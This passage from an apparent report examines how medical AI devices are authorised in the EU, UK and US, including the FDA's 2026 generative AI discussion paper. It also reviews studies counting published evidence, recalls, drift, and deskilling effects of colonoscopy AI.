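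Outsiders can't read most of this material. The regulation protects commercially confidential information, and makers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. For a class IIa image-reading tool, a hospital can check that the certificate exists but has to ask the company for the evidence. A GRASP grader might find no public evidence and give a low grade to a product whose file contains three good validations.

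The EU's AI Act adds further duties, though none requires proof that patients do better. It treats a medical device with AI as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most software in class IIa and above. Makers will have to manage the quality of training data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The notified body is supposed to check that the maker meets its duties under both laws in one assessment.

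The Act, passed in 2024, originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties on medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply directly. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language models inside many assistants, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but these concern the model and do not replace authorisation of a medical product built on it.

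### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, while Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law. A maker of class I software declares that the software meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. Higher classes need a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Great Britain also accepts the CE mark, so many products are sold there on the basis of a European review. The MHRA therefore doesn't usually examine the clinical evidence itself before a tool goes on sale, but it registers devices, investigates incidents and can act against unsafe devices.

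The older rules put much decision-support software in class I, where nobody outside the company has to review it. In a call for evidence that drew 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People satisfied with the rules were probably less likely to respond, but the figure is still high.

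The call for evidence was for the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, reported in October that the government had accepted all 44. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the main proposal to the "L-plates" that learner drivers display in Britain. A new AI model would first get a limited authorisation, for use under close supervision. To get a fuller one, its maker would have to show that the model was safe and worked well in practice. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, and a way for the public to look up safety information, including incidents, for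 a specific device.

Staged authorisation could produce evidence that regulators now rarely require, because a maker would have to collect results from real clinics to keep its product on the market. A hospital that counted only faults and complaints could learn that the software ran smoothly without learning whether it helped anyone. Comparing clinics that use the software with similar clinics still waiting for it would be much more informative.

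Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. The MHRA release also quotes the head of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in British hospitals, as saying that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would gain from more monitoring, but the history of the Epic model supports his point. The recommendations don't change the law, so the present rules apply until the government and the MHRA replace them.

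### The lowest evidence that each pathway could accept

No regulator uses GRASP or publishes a minimum grade, so the table gives estimates of the lowest grade a tool's evidence could receive if the maker published all of it.

| Pathway | Lowest evidence that could be enough | What depends on the product |
|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exclusion | None that anyone checks before sale | Whether the software meets all four conditions, or falls under the FDA's policy of not enforcing the rules |
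| US 510(k) clearance | C0 for simple software with only technical tests, about C2 for most diagnostic AI | Software that helps a radiologist find disease may need a reader study (B2) |
| US De Novo | About C2 | Software that works without a doctor may need a prospective accuracy study, which is still phase C |
| US premarket approval | Possibly C2 or B2 for diagnostic software | Software that controls treatment would probably need a clinical trial |
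| US change plan | The tests that the FDA agreed to in advance, often accuracy on stored data | The type of change and its risk |
| EU or British class I | About C3, with no outside review before sale | Whether the maker has put the software in the right class |
| EU class IIa or IIb | About C2, or less if clinical data aren't appropriate | The claimed benefit and how new the method is |
| EU class III | About C2, from a clinical investigation that measures accuracy | Whether an exception applies, and whether the maker claims better health outcomes |
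| British class IIa or above | About C2 | The class, and whether the product relies on a CE mark |

Reviewers often ask for more than the minimum. For a tool that reads medical images, they normally want tests on scans that the developers didn't use for training and that come from several hospitals and types of scanner. This testing could amount to C1 if the maker ran it as separate validations.

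None of the pathways generally requires evidence of a tool's effects on patients in routine care, which can't be measured before the tool is on sale. Makers could run randomised trials before authorisation, as drug companies do, but regulators don't insist on them for most diagnostic software. A maker needs evidence about deaths to claim that its software reduces them, but accuracy may be enough if it claims only that the software finds bleeds, so makers have a good reason to claim less.

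### Powers that a grader lacks

Published studies tend to be favourable, and a grader can't do much about that. Regulators can ask for a company's unpublished test results and the underlying data. An application for premarket approval has to cover unfavourable data the company knows about. In a 510(k) application, the company has to certify that it hasn't left out any material fact. A company could still lie or choose an easy test set, but lying to a regulator can bring legal penalties.

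Regulators and notified bodies can also inspect how a company designs and tests software, handles complaints and fixes faults. A published accuracy study can't show whether a company would notice that a software update had stopped alerts from reaching doctors' screens. The FDA usually inspects a maker before granting premarket approval, but doesn't routinely do so before a 510(k) clearance. In the EU, notified bodies audit makers of class IIa and higher devices before certifying them, then normally once a year, with an unannounced audit at least every five years.

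Makers have to report serious harm after a device goes on sale. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred, and hospitals have reporting duties too. In the EU, the limit is 15 days for most serious incidents and 10 for deaths. Great Britain strengthened its rules on post-market surveillance in June 2025. By contrast, a grader learns about harm only if somebody studies it and publishes the results.

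Regulators can act on what they find. The FDA can order a recall, require further studies of some devices, and withdraw an approval. European and British authorities can restrict a device or take it off the market. Most recalls are technically voluntary, but a company is more likely to volunteer if it knows the regulator can force it. These powers are mainly useful against faulty or dangerous devices, and computer-aided mammography stayed legal despite its poor results.

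### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the first as what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully on its own. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that explains a blood test would usually be near the bottom of both scales, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would be near the top. But Covington points out that the FDA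 doesn't explain how the scales relate to its three device classes, or how much evidence each combination would need. The FDA also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. For example, according to MedTech Dive, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users wellness recommendations, and said the feature didn't need a premarket submission.

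The most novel idea is to assess software somewhat like doctors, who pass exams, work under supervision and face periodic checks. Benchmarks would first test the software's knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, using options such as stored patient data, a silent run, actors playing patients, review by clinicians or a prospective study.

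These options differ greatly in strength. A silent run, for example, can't show whether clinicians would follow bad advice. The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. A medical exam works partly because a person who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost certainly read a drug chart, but a language model might pass the exam and still make mistakes on the chart that no doctor would. Lenz suggests that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation device makers already do, and that the new names may not make things clearer.

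The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a tool is sold in return for closer monitoring after. Makers might repeat the benchmarks regularly and have clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz notes that the agency has allowed for a similar trade-off in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Another proposal deals with companies that build a product on someone else's model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about it, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. This might help a device maker that doesn't know what data the model was trained on. However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective.

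RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments on generative AI medical devices. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. These groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also wants developers to be accountable. It supports change plans and "sandboxes", supervised test settings that the federal government and the states would run together.

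In an earlier FDA consultation, the American Hospital Association raised concerns about monitoring on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the association asked the FDA to keep monitoring from becoming too burdensome, and warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technology for it. This is a serious problem for the proposed trade-off, because if the FDA accepts weaker evidence before sale and relies on monitoring to catch problems, patients at hospitals that can't monitor would bear more of the risk. Making developers do the monitoring would help, but they would need data from those same hospitals.

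Businesses mostly worry about unpredictable requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales as a guide to how much evidence a maker needs, but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants clear criteria with worked examples, because two companies might otherwise describe similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It argues that software for patients shouldn't automatically count as riskier, since a tool that suggests questions for the next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medicine.

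The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent. The Chamber has a commercial interest in this position, since a narrow test is easier to pass. But it is probably right about the science, because a high average score could hide a failure to recognise emergencies. It also makes the useful point that regulators should count false alarms as well as missed cases, since sending healthy people to hospital does some harm.

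Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. Software that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision could resemble both a doctor and a product, and the discussion paper doesn't settle who would regulate it.

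Formal policy could be months or years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy through its decisions on individual products, and it may well do the same with the first generative AI devices.

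## How much evidence approved tools turn out to have

Regulators generally don't ask for proof that diagnostic software helps patients, but companies and researchers can still publish it. Several teams have measured what share of authorised products have any published evidence. Their results range from 0.9% to 66%, mostly because they looked for evidence in different ways.

### Radiology products in Europe

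In 2020, van Leeuwen and colleagues listed 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for product and maker names, checked the makers' websites and asked the makers for papers. They found 237 peer-reviewed papers that tested a product on patient data its developers hadn't used for training, but these papers covered only 36 of the products.

Antonissen and colleagues did a similar search in 2023 for papers on 173 products and found at least one for 66% of them. The share with a paper at efficacy levels 3 to 6, which run from the effect on radiologists' diagnoses to the effect on society, had risen from 18% to 31%. A product can reach level 3 with a reader study, so the 31% may include products that haven't been proven to help patients.

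The improvement came mostly from products that had been on sale longer. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, and the share with one at level 3 or above rose from 20% to 43%. By subtraction, about half of the 88 newer products had a paper and about a fifth had one at level 3 or above, much like the whole market in 2020. Evidence seems to accumulate after products go on sale. Part of the rise may also come from looser criteria, since the follow-up's published rules include nothing about independent test data.

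The papers themselves changed less. The table compares the original 237 papers with the 421 that Antonissen and colleagues added.

| Share of papers | Original 237 | Added 421 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or clinical feasibility (level 1) | 23% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the software alone (level 2) | 65% | 57% |
| Levels 3 to 6 | 22% | 24% |
| Independent of the maker | 49% | 45% |
| Prospective | 19% | 16% |
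| Data from several centres | 30% | 41% |

Only the increases in level 1 papers and in data from several centres were statistically significant. The small declines in independent and prospective studies could easily be due to chance, but newer research shows no sign of being more independent or more often prospective.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues originally put 64 of the 237 papers (27%) at level 3 or above, but the follow-up puts only 53 of the same papers there. Neither paper explains the difference, but the most likely reason is double counting. A paper that covers both treatment and costs belongs to levels 4 and 6, so adding up the level totals counts it twice. The other figures fit this explanation, since the count for level 1, which has two sub-levels, dropped from 63 to 54, while the count for level 2, which has none, stayed at 153. The share of papers at level 3 or above stayed near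 a quarter between the two reviews, falling slightly if the old figure is used and rising slightly if the new one is.

### Lung screening and pathology

*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancer. The review extended the earlier set of papers to January 2025 and left out studies of prototypes. Six products had no papers, and the other ten had 60 between them. Only four of those papers tested the software prospectively, and only 24 used scans from lung cancer screening.

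Of the 60 papers, 42 measured accuracy, 15 looked at the effect on diagnosis and one at the effect on treatment. None measured patients' health or the cost to society. Yet German rules from 2024 require computer-assisted detection for every lung screening scan. Outcome studies are lacking partly because organised lung screening is still new in much of Europe, so researchers have had few programmes in which to follow patients for years.

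The evidence is also thin for software that analyses images of stained tissue. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) found 26 such products on the European and British markets, of which 11 (42%) had a peer-reviewed external validation. Only 4 of the 23 publications it found were independent of the makers. Of the 15 products with any publication, 7 received authorisation before their first publication appeared.

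A product that counts as having evidence may have very little. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. More than half of the products (135) had only one study, while one chest X-ray product had 34. Results vary a lot between hospitals, so one study shouldn't reassure a buyer much.

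### Devices authorised in the United States

The lowest figures come from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. For each AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they searched the FDA's online summary for a trial number from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. They then searched PubMed for papers that included those numbers.

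The researchers linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They describe these trials as prospective, but their breakdown classes four as retrospective. Twelve devices (0.9%) had results on the register, and twelve (0.9%) had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

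This method misses a lot of research, including unregistered trials and most trials that began after the FDA wrote its summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically search for unregistered studies. The paper's title is too strong, because researchers may have tested how other devices affect patient outcomes in studies that the FDA's summaries don't mention.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the same FDA list, with 691 devices authorised by July 2023. The researchers searched two research databases by device name, manufacturer or institution, with up to three searches per device. They found peer-reviewed research for 272 devices (39%), though 160 of these had only one or two papers.

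*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) relied on the FDA's documents alone, covering 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218, and were unclear for 180. At least 53 of the studies were prospective, 12 of them randomised. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only 34 trials using a longer list of devices, so their method missed prospective studies even in the FDA's own records.

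Counts based on these documents also disagree. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found clinical testing for only 29% of 717 radiology devices, and tests that included a human user for 8%. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports some clinical testing for 77% of orthopaedic devices, most of it retrospective. Specialties differ, and researchers also use different definitions. In a count reported by MedTech Dive, 148 of 292 devices with validation data had prospective studies, a much higher share than Windecker and colleagues found. The researchers behind the MedTech Dive figure counted a study as prospective if it tested the device in patient care or used data collected after the study started.

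### Why 66% and 0.9% can both be right

| Count | Products | Where the researchers looked | Share with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues | 100 radiology products in Europe | PubMed by name, makers' websites, requests to makers | 36% had a paper |
| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 radiology products in Europe | PubMed by name, makers' websites, a product register | 66% had a paper |
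| Antonissen and colleagues, lung screening | 16 lung nodule products in Europe | The same sources, to January 2025 | 63% had a paper |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices of all kinds | Two research databases, by name | 39% had a paper |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 US devices of all kinds | FDA documents | 56% reported a clinical study |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 US devices of all kinds | Papers linked to trial numbers in FDA summaries | 0.9% had a linked paper |

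Most of the gap between 66% and 0.9% comes from the search method. Lin and colleagues and Abulibdeh and colleagues both started from the FDA's list, but one team searched by name and found papers for 39% of devices, while the other followed trial numbers and found papers for 0.9%. The later list contains more new devices, so there has been less time for papers about them to appear, but that can't explain a forty-fold difference.

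Differences in the types of product help explain the rest of the gap, from 39% to 66%. The European reviews covered software that analyses images. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) shows that the FDA's list is much broader. Of the list's 1,614 entries up to June 2026, 399 were for imaging systems such as CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners. Researchers probably write fewer papers about the AI inside a particular scanner than about a program sold to find lung cancer.

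The FDA's list counts authorisations, so a new version of a product can get its own entry. Alshahrani grouped versions of the same product together, which reduced 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues removed duplicates but still had a higher total, 1,357, from a list that ends earlier, so they probably counted some products more than once. This makes little difference to their result. If only 900 distinct products remained after removing repeats and scanners, 12 papers would still equal only 1.3% of that number.

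The age of the products also affects how much evidence they have. The number of US authorisations grew by about 35% a year from 2016 to 2025, and three-fifths of the list dates from 2023 or later. But in Europe, the number of new radiology products on the register fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, which gave researchers time to study the existing ones. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall to a saturated market and stricter European rules.

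The 66% is therefore a better guide to whether a hospital will find anything published about an image-reading product. The 0.9% mainly shows how rarely the FDA's public records can be traced to a registered trial with a published paper. The studies agree more closely on how few devices have evidence about patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues found three devices with such evidence, Lin and colleagues found three whose FDA summaries reported it, and the lung-screening review found none.

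### Has approval outrun the evidence?

Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that clearance has far outpaced clinical validation. However, none of these counts includes the unpublished evidence in regulators' files. Most of the evidence behind CE marks stays private, and the results of monitoring after sale can too. The FDA publishes summaries, but not everything it receives. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that the lack of public evidence doesn't show that the devices are unsafe or that oversight was deficient.

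The files probably contain many unpublished accuracy tests, so the share of products that nobody has tested is likely to be well below the 34% that had no paper in 2023. They are less likely to contain many unpublished trials of patient outcomes, because a company with favourable results would have a strong reason to publish them.

A product's file may not have been checked by anyone outside the company. At least 32 of the 100 European radiology products in the 2020 count were self-certified class I devices, and 24 of the 26 pathology products were self-certified under the equivalent rules for laboratory tests. Stricter European rules are moving much of this software into classes that need outside review, but older products can stay on sale for several years under transitional arrangements.

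Another objection is that many products don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that accuracy is enough for measuring tools, and measurement was the main task of 33 of the 100 products they reviewed. Nobody would expect a mortality trial for a program that reduces noise in an MRI scan either. A low share of products with outcome trials is therefore not a failure in itself. The share among tools whose makers claim better outcomes, or whose errors could seriously harm patients, would be more useful, but none of these reviews reports it.

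This objection doesn't excuse a lack of published accuracy studies. If a measuring tool only needs to be shown to be accurate, hospitals should at least be able to read the evidence. In 2023, about 59 of the 173 European radiology products had no peer-reviewed paper, and it is fair to say that these were approved before there was public evidence for them. Whether the published evidence for the other products is enough depends on what the software is for.

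In two analyses, medical AI devices without reported studies were recalled more often than those with them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 US devices had been recalled, and that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one.

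Much of that difference may come from the type of device. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Lin and colleagues list recalls for hardware faults such as a weak battery and a probe handle that could crack. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. A missing study may therefore be a mild warning sign, though a device that is never recalled may still not help patients.

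## What a grade can and cannot show about safety in use

A GRASP grade in phase A is evidence about safety, because clinicians have used the tool on patients and researchers have measured the results. PECARN, the American head injury rule, got its A2 partly because two observational studies found that doctors who used it ordered fewer scans with no loss of safety. The rule therefore worked for ordinary emergency doctors in those hospitals, and any harm it did was too rare or too mild for the researchers to notice. A grade in phase B or C gives much less assurance, because the tool may never have been used in a patient's care.

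A grade gives assurance only about what the researchers measured. GRASP counts better efficiency as a benefit, so a tool could reach A1 through a trial that measured reading time but not missed diagnoses.

### Rare harms and small groups

Suppose doctors use a tool 300 times and no patient comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

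(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a tool is used n times without harm and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmless uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmed patients in a million uses. The true rate may well be far lower, but 300 uses are too few to show that. To get the limit down to 1 in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 uses without harm.

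Even good trials can miss rare harms. The first trial of the Ottawa knee rule covered 3,907 patients and found no missed fractures. If doctors had applied the rule to all of them, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of missed fractures would be about 1 in 1,300. The actual limit is higher because some of the patients were in comparison groups. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article in the BMJ, gave the same warning to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths.

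The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. If the researchers would have caught only half of the serious cases, the limit for 300 uses doubles to 2%.

Software adds a difficulty because its errors tend to repeat. If a bleed detector misreads every scan from one brand of scanner, testing it on 300 scans from other brands will not reveal the fault, and a hospital that uses the affected brand could get misread scans on the first day. The rule of three therefore applies only to uses that resemble those in the study.

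Many harms also happen without the tool. Some patients with sepsis die whatever the software does, so researchers can detect extra deaths only by comparing groups. By the earlier formula for trial sizes, detecting a rise in mortality from 1% to 1.1%, or one extra death per 1,000 patients, would take about 163,000 patients per group. No trial described so far that measured deaths was large enough to detect such a rise.

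The limits are much wider for small groups of patients. The rule of three also applies to age and sex groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drugs. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 85, the harm rate in that group could be as high as about 10%.

Often a grader can't do this calculation because papers don't describe the patients. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered 390 papers on clinical models from 2020 and 2021, and 84% of them gave no breakdown by race or ethnicity. Windecker and colleagues found the same problem in studies of devices that companies later recalled. Thirteen of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, but only one of those studies gave results by sex and only two by age. For most of these devices, nobody could have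 used the published results to check whether the device worked worse for women or older people, though this doesn't mean that the missing results led to the recalls.

### Differences between hospitals

AI for colonoscopy shows how much results can vary. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the software marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

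Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Under GRASP, evidence like this would probably earn a product a grade of A1. But when Zhou's hospital tried one of these products for three months, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the hospital stopped using the product.

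The benefit of an AI product may depend partly on the experience of the doctor using it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. When the seven less experienced doctors started using AI, their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. The rate for the six experienced doctors did not clearly change (28.3% before, 26.7% after). A hospital with mostly experienced doctors could therefore gain little from a product with an excellent grade.

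### Drift and new versions

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in patients, equipment, records or practice. For example, at the start of the British and Irish records, EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model described earlier, predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred. Ten years later it predicted 2.7 times as many. Any grade based on the early studies would have stayed the same over that period.

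Otokiti and colleagues describe how drift can start without any change to the software. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a sepsis model may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital starts testing many more patients, the order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis and the model performs worse. Staff would have little reason to connect the two, especially if different departments run the laboratory and the software.

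The simplest way to correct drift is to adjust the model's baseline risk to match how common the condition now is. Developers can also rescale all the predictors' weights together, change individual weights, or rebuild the model on new data. Only 9% of the 390 papers mentioned any plan for updating, but almost all of those models were still research projects, so the figure reflects academic practice more than products on sale.

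Every correction creates a new version, and the published evidence usually describes an older one. Versions can differ greatly, as the two versions of Epic's sepsis model did. That update helped, but many hospitals were still using the first version three years later. A single grade for "the Epic sepsis model" based on the newer studies would reassure those hospitals about software they didn't have. If an update makes a model worse, hospitals that install it will still see the old version's good grade.

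### Studies that nobody publishes

Unpublished failures make a tool look more useful than it is, and they can also hide harm. Suppose six hospitals each use a tool 300 times. Four see no serious harm and publish their results. The other two each see three cases of serious harm, drop the tool and publish nothing. A grader would find no serious harm in 1,200 published uses, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.25%. Across all six hospitals, there were 6 cases in 1,800 uses, or 0.33%, which is above that limit even though every published paper was accurate.

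It is hard to measure how often this happens with medical AI, since unpublished studies are hard to find. In the count of FDA-authorised devices described in the previous section, 34 were linked to registered trials, and only 12 of those had a published paper. Some of the other trials may still be running, so this is weak evidence that companies are hiding bad results. Disappointing local trials may be more likely to go unpublished. Zhou's hospital published its result, but a hospital without researchers would probably let the contract lapse without publishing anything.

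### Effects on doctors' skill

A grade describes what happens while clinicians use the tool, not how the same clinicians perform without it, for example when the tool is down or after they move to another hospital. If they have come to rely on the tool, they may do worse without it than they did before they had it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the AI only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from about three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).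 The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop can't be attributed to beginners.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they couldn't adjust for every way the new patients might have differed. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which may fall when doctors are busier. Zhou considers this an important omission.

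The drop was also uneven, at 12.1 points in the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) but less than one point in the centre with the lowest (21.7%). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one.

The most puzzling result is the 25.3% detection rate in examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had any AI. Either the doctors had become so much worse at finding adenomas that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer of them. Three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, although they could become less attentive much faster.

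If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on some of the trials behind high grades. When the same doctors examine patients with and without AI, relying on the software could make them perform worse without it and so exaggerate its benefit. The Polish figures would fit this, since AI seems to add about 3 points if one looks only at the later period. Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI.

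In the third phase of the Norwegian trial, after the clinics had removed the AI software, the experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% before they had AI. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group.

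The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be a lapse of attention that passes once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

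*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study and the Norwegian trial cover the same procedure, and their findings may not apply to radiologists or to doctors who use language models.

### Whether better-tested devices are safer

If grades are a guide to safety, devices with stronger evidence should cause fewer problems. Recalls are the nearest thing to a direct test of this. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They used FDA summaries to divide the devices into those with no reported validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

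Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. On these figures, some testing goes with fewer recalls than none, but devices with a prospective trial had about as many as those tested on existing data, which is the more interesting comparison for grading. The figures are weak because they come from only 60 devices and leave out every device that was never recalled. A prospective trial might prevent the first recall without affecting the number of later ones.

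Recalls were more strongly linked to the type of company than to the testing. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, which gives customers more chances to notice a fault. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, but not for sales or whether the product included hardware.

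Ren and colleagues did include hardware in their later analysis of 903 devices. Products that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the risk of recall at any given time (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices whose documents left it unclear whether there had been a clinical study had 1.39 times the risk of those with a study (0.84 to 3.52), so the true effect could be zero or large. They describe this as an increased risk, but they had decided to do so whenever the probability of an increase was at least 80%, which is a fairly lenient standard.

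*PROACTIVE-AI* presents a model that predicts recalls, in which the most influential factor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. The model uses Lee and colleagues' data, so it is not independent support for their findings. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was unable to confirm their numbers.

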